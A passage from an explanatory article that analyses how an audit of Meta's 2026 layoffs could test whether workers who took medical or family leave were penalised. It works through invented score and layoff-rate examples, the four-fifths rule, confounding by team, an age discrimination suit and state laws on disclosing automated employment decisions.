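| Dates of leave and accommodation requests | Leave during the period that a rating or score covered | A rating that her manager completed before the leave |
| The same records for colleagues Meta kept | A colleague with a weaker record for the time worked kept his job | Every colleague Meta kept had a stronger record |

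The recalculation has to include everyone in the group. Suppose a leader cuts the two people with the lowest scores from a group of ten. The table shows the bottom four, including Tom and Priya, who took leave.

| Employee | Original score | Score without the effect of leave |
|---|---|---|
| Lee | 68 | 68 |
| Tom | 64 | 74 |
| Priya | 61 | 66 |
| Sam | 50 | 50 |

The leader cut Priya and Sam. If the auditor corrects only Priya's score, she moves above Tom and would have kept her job. But Tom also took leave, and correcting his score too puts Priya back in the bottom two. Meta could then argue that it would have laid her off anyway. She could reply that under *Bachelder* she only has to prove that her leave was a negative factor.

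If her correct score had been 70, she would have ranked above Lee, and she would have lost her job because of the leave. That would be strong evidence, provided the leader had used the score.

If leaders used only ratings, as Doan's account implies, the correction would be harder because a manager's judgment doesn't follow a formula. The auditor could ask what rating would have saved the worker's job. Leave could easily explain the difference if she needed one more grade and had missed five months of the year, but probably not if she needed the top grade and had missed two weeks. Another reviewer could also rate the whole group's work again, looking only at the time each person was present.

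According to the complaint, quoted by Finet, the audit would identify plaintiffs whose selection "cannot be justified" on neutral grounds. This is a poor test for the workers to propose, because an auditor could justify a layoff with a reason the leader never considered, such as a missing skill, when the leader had actually relied on a rating lowered by leave. The auditor should check the reasons that leaders recorded at the time before looking for others.

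#### What would clear Meta

If an audit found that nobody used activity data, AI-use scores or an AI-generated ranking, it would disprove the workers' best-known allegation. To clear Meta of a worker's leave claim, the auditor would also need to find that her leave had not lowered her rating or changed her job level, and that nobody had selected her because of it. Meta could be cleared in Doe 15's case if his records confirm its account that his low rating came before his illness and request for leave. Missing records would be much weaker evidence for Meta, since they could not show what a leader saw.

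### Testing for a pattern across the company

Even if the audit supported several of the 26 workers, it would not show how often Meta penalised leave, because these workers came together over their leave or accommodations. If 10% of Meta's staff had taken leave in the two years before the cuts, an unbiased selection of 8,000 people would have included about 800 of them, and the 26 plaintiffs would be about 3% of those. Showing a pattern would require comparing layoff rates between staff who had taken leave and staff who had not.

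Consider an invented company with 1,000 employees, of whom 120 took leave. It lays off 100 people, and 24 of them had taken leave.

| | Employees | Laid off | Layoff rate | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took leave | 120 | 24 | 20% | 80% |
| Did not take leave | 880 | 76 | 8.6% | 91.4% |

If leave made no difference, about 12 of the 100 people laid off would have taken it. That number would typically vary by chance by about three, the standard deviation. The actual figure is 12 higher than expected, or about 3.9 standard deviations. A gap this large would occur by chance well under once in 1,000 tries. Courts have often treated a difference of more than two or three standard deviations as suspicious.

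Yet the company passes the four-fifths rule, a common rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978 for comparing groups such as men and women. Under this rule, a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate suggests a disparate impact. In a layoff the favourable result is keeping the job, so an employer can compare retention rates. Here the retention rates are 80% and 91.4%, which gives a ratio of about 0.88, above the 0.8 threshold.

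The rule is too lenient here because most people keep their jobs in a 10% cut, so both retention rates are high. The company could lay off 31 of the 120 leave-takers and still pass, even though their layoff rate would be more than three times their colleagues'. An arbitrator should give more weight to the layoff rates and the z-score.

#### Job and team

The difference could also have an innocent explanation. For example, the company may have cut one team much more deeply than the others, and many people on that team may have taken leave.

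| | Took leave: laid off / employees | Did not take leave: laid off / employees |
|---|---|---|
| Team with deep cuts | 21 of 70 (30%) | 39 of 130 (30%) |
| Rest of the company | 3 of 50 (6%) | 37 of 750 (4.9%) |

The totals are the same as before, but the large gap has disappeared. Leave-takers lost their jobs more often because of where they worked. If they instead worked mostly in teams that the company spared, a company-wide comparison could hide a penalty within each team.

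Controlling for everything would be a mistake, however. If managers gave low ratings to people who took leave, comparing only employees with the same rating would remove the effect the analyst is looking for. Job level raises the same problem for the manager Meta allegedly demoted after his medical leave. A careful analyst would use each person's job and rating from before the leave, or calculate the results both ways.

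Results from a single team can also mislead. Suppose a leader cuts two people from a group of 20 that includes three leave-takers, and both had taken leave. Random selection would produce this result only about 1.6% of the time, but among 400 such groups it would happen about six times. The analyst should compare people within each group and then combine the results across the company. Meta could object that a single arbitration does not justify producing so much data. That objection is stronger when a worker claims that her own leave counted against her than when she claims that a criterion had a disparate impact.

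#### Leave and sex

Strong evidence that leave-takers were laid off more often might not prove a disparate impact on women. Suppose the same company has 400 women and 600 men, and 80 of the women and 40 of the men took leave. If one in five leave-takers of each sex lost their jobs, and men and women who took no leave were laid off at the same lower rate as each other, the company would have laid off about 44 women (11%) and 56 men (9.3%), a difference that chance could easily produce.

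Most women in this example took no leave, so the figures for women as a whole understate the effect on those who did. The leave figures would support claims under the Family and Medical Leave Act, but a claim of disparate impact on women under Title VII would probably fail without further evidence. It would help the workers to request data on leave and sex separately.

### The age discrimination suit

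Nicolas Franchet, a 54-year-old former senior director, sued Meta in March 2026 over the February 2025 cuts. Unlike the 26 workers, he gives a figure for the disparity he alleges. According to de Boer's *Lawsuit Claims Meta Platforms Targeted Older Workers in Layoffs*, he says Meta dismissed workers over 40 at 2.5 times the rate of younger colleagues. Ynetnews gives the same ratio but puts the dividing line at 50. De Boer's version fits federal age discrimination law better, because the law protects workers aged 40 and over, but neither account includes the numbers needed to check the ratio.

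The size of the gap is also unclear from the ratio alone. In a 5% cut, for example, the same ratio could result from Meta dismissing 10% of older workers and 4% of younger ones. The retention rates would then be 90% and 96%, which again pass the four-fifths rule. Job, team and seniority could explain some of the difference. Franchet's figures also do not apply to the 2026 layoffs, which used a different process.

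De Boer reports that the figures came from data Meta shared with the employees it dismissed. Meta probably shared the data because federal law required it to. When an employer asks a group of laid-off workers aged 40 or over to give up their age discrimination claims, typically in return for severance pay, it must tell them the job titles and ages of the people it selected for the layoff and of those it kept. The disclosure must cover each "decisional unit", the term Doan also used for the groups in the 2026 layoffs.

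Federal law does not require a similar list for leave. But any of the 26 who received an age list in May could use it to identify the colleagues in her group and then ask the arbitrator for their leave and rating records.

### Laws that require disclosure

Some states have begun to require employers to disclose more about automated decisions. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 requires employers to tell staff when they use AI in decisions such as dismissal, and at least one of the plaintiffs lives in Illinois. But the law does not require employers to disclose an employee's score, and Meta says it did not use AI to choose whom to lay off.

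California's privacy regulations, adopted in 2025, go further. From January 2027, employees will have the right to ask how automated technology was used to make a significant decision about them, including dismissal, but that is too late for the May layoffs. The right also applies only where technology replaces or nearly replaces human decision-making, so an employer could avoid it by giving a manager real authority over the result, even if the manager looked at a score.

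Another California proposal, AB 1018, would require bias testing, according to Carlton Fields. It had not become law when the firm wrote about the case in the summer of 2026. Such testing would help a worker like those at Meta only if it compared people who had taken leave with people who had not, and if she could see the results.
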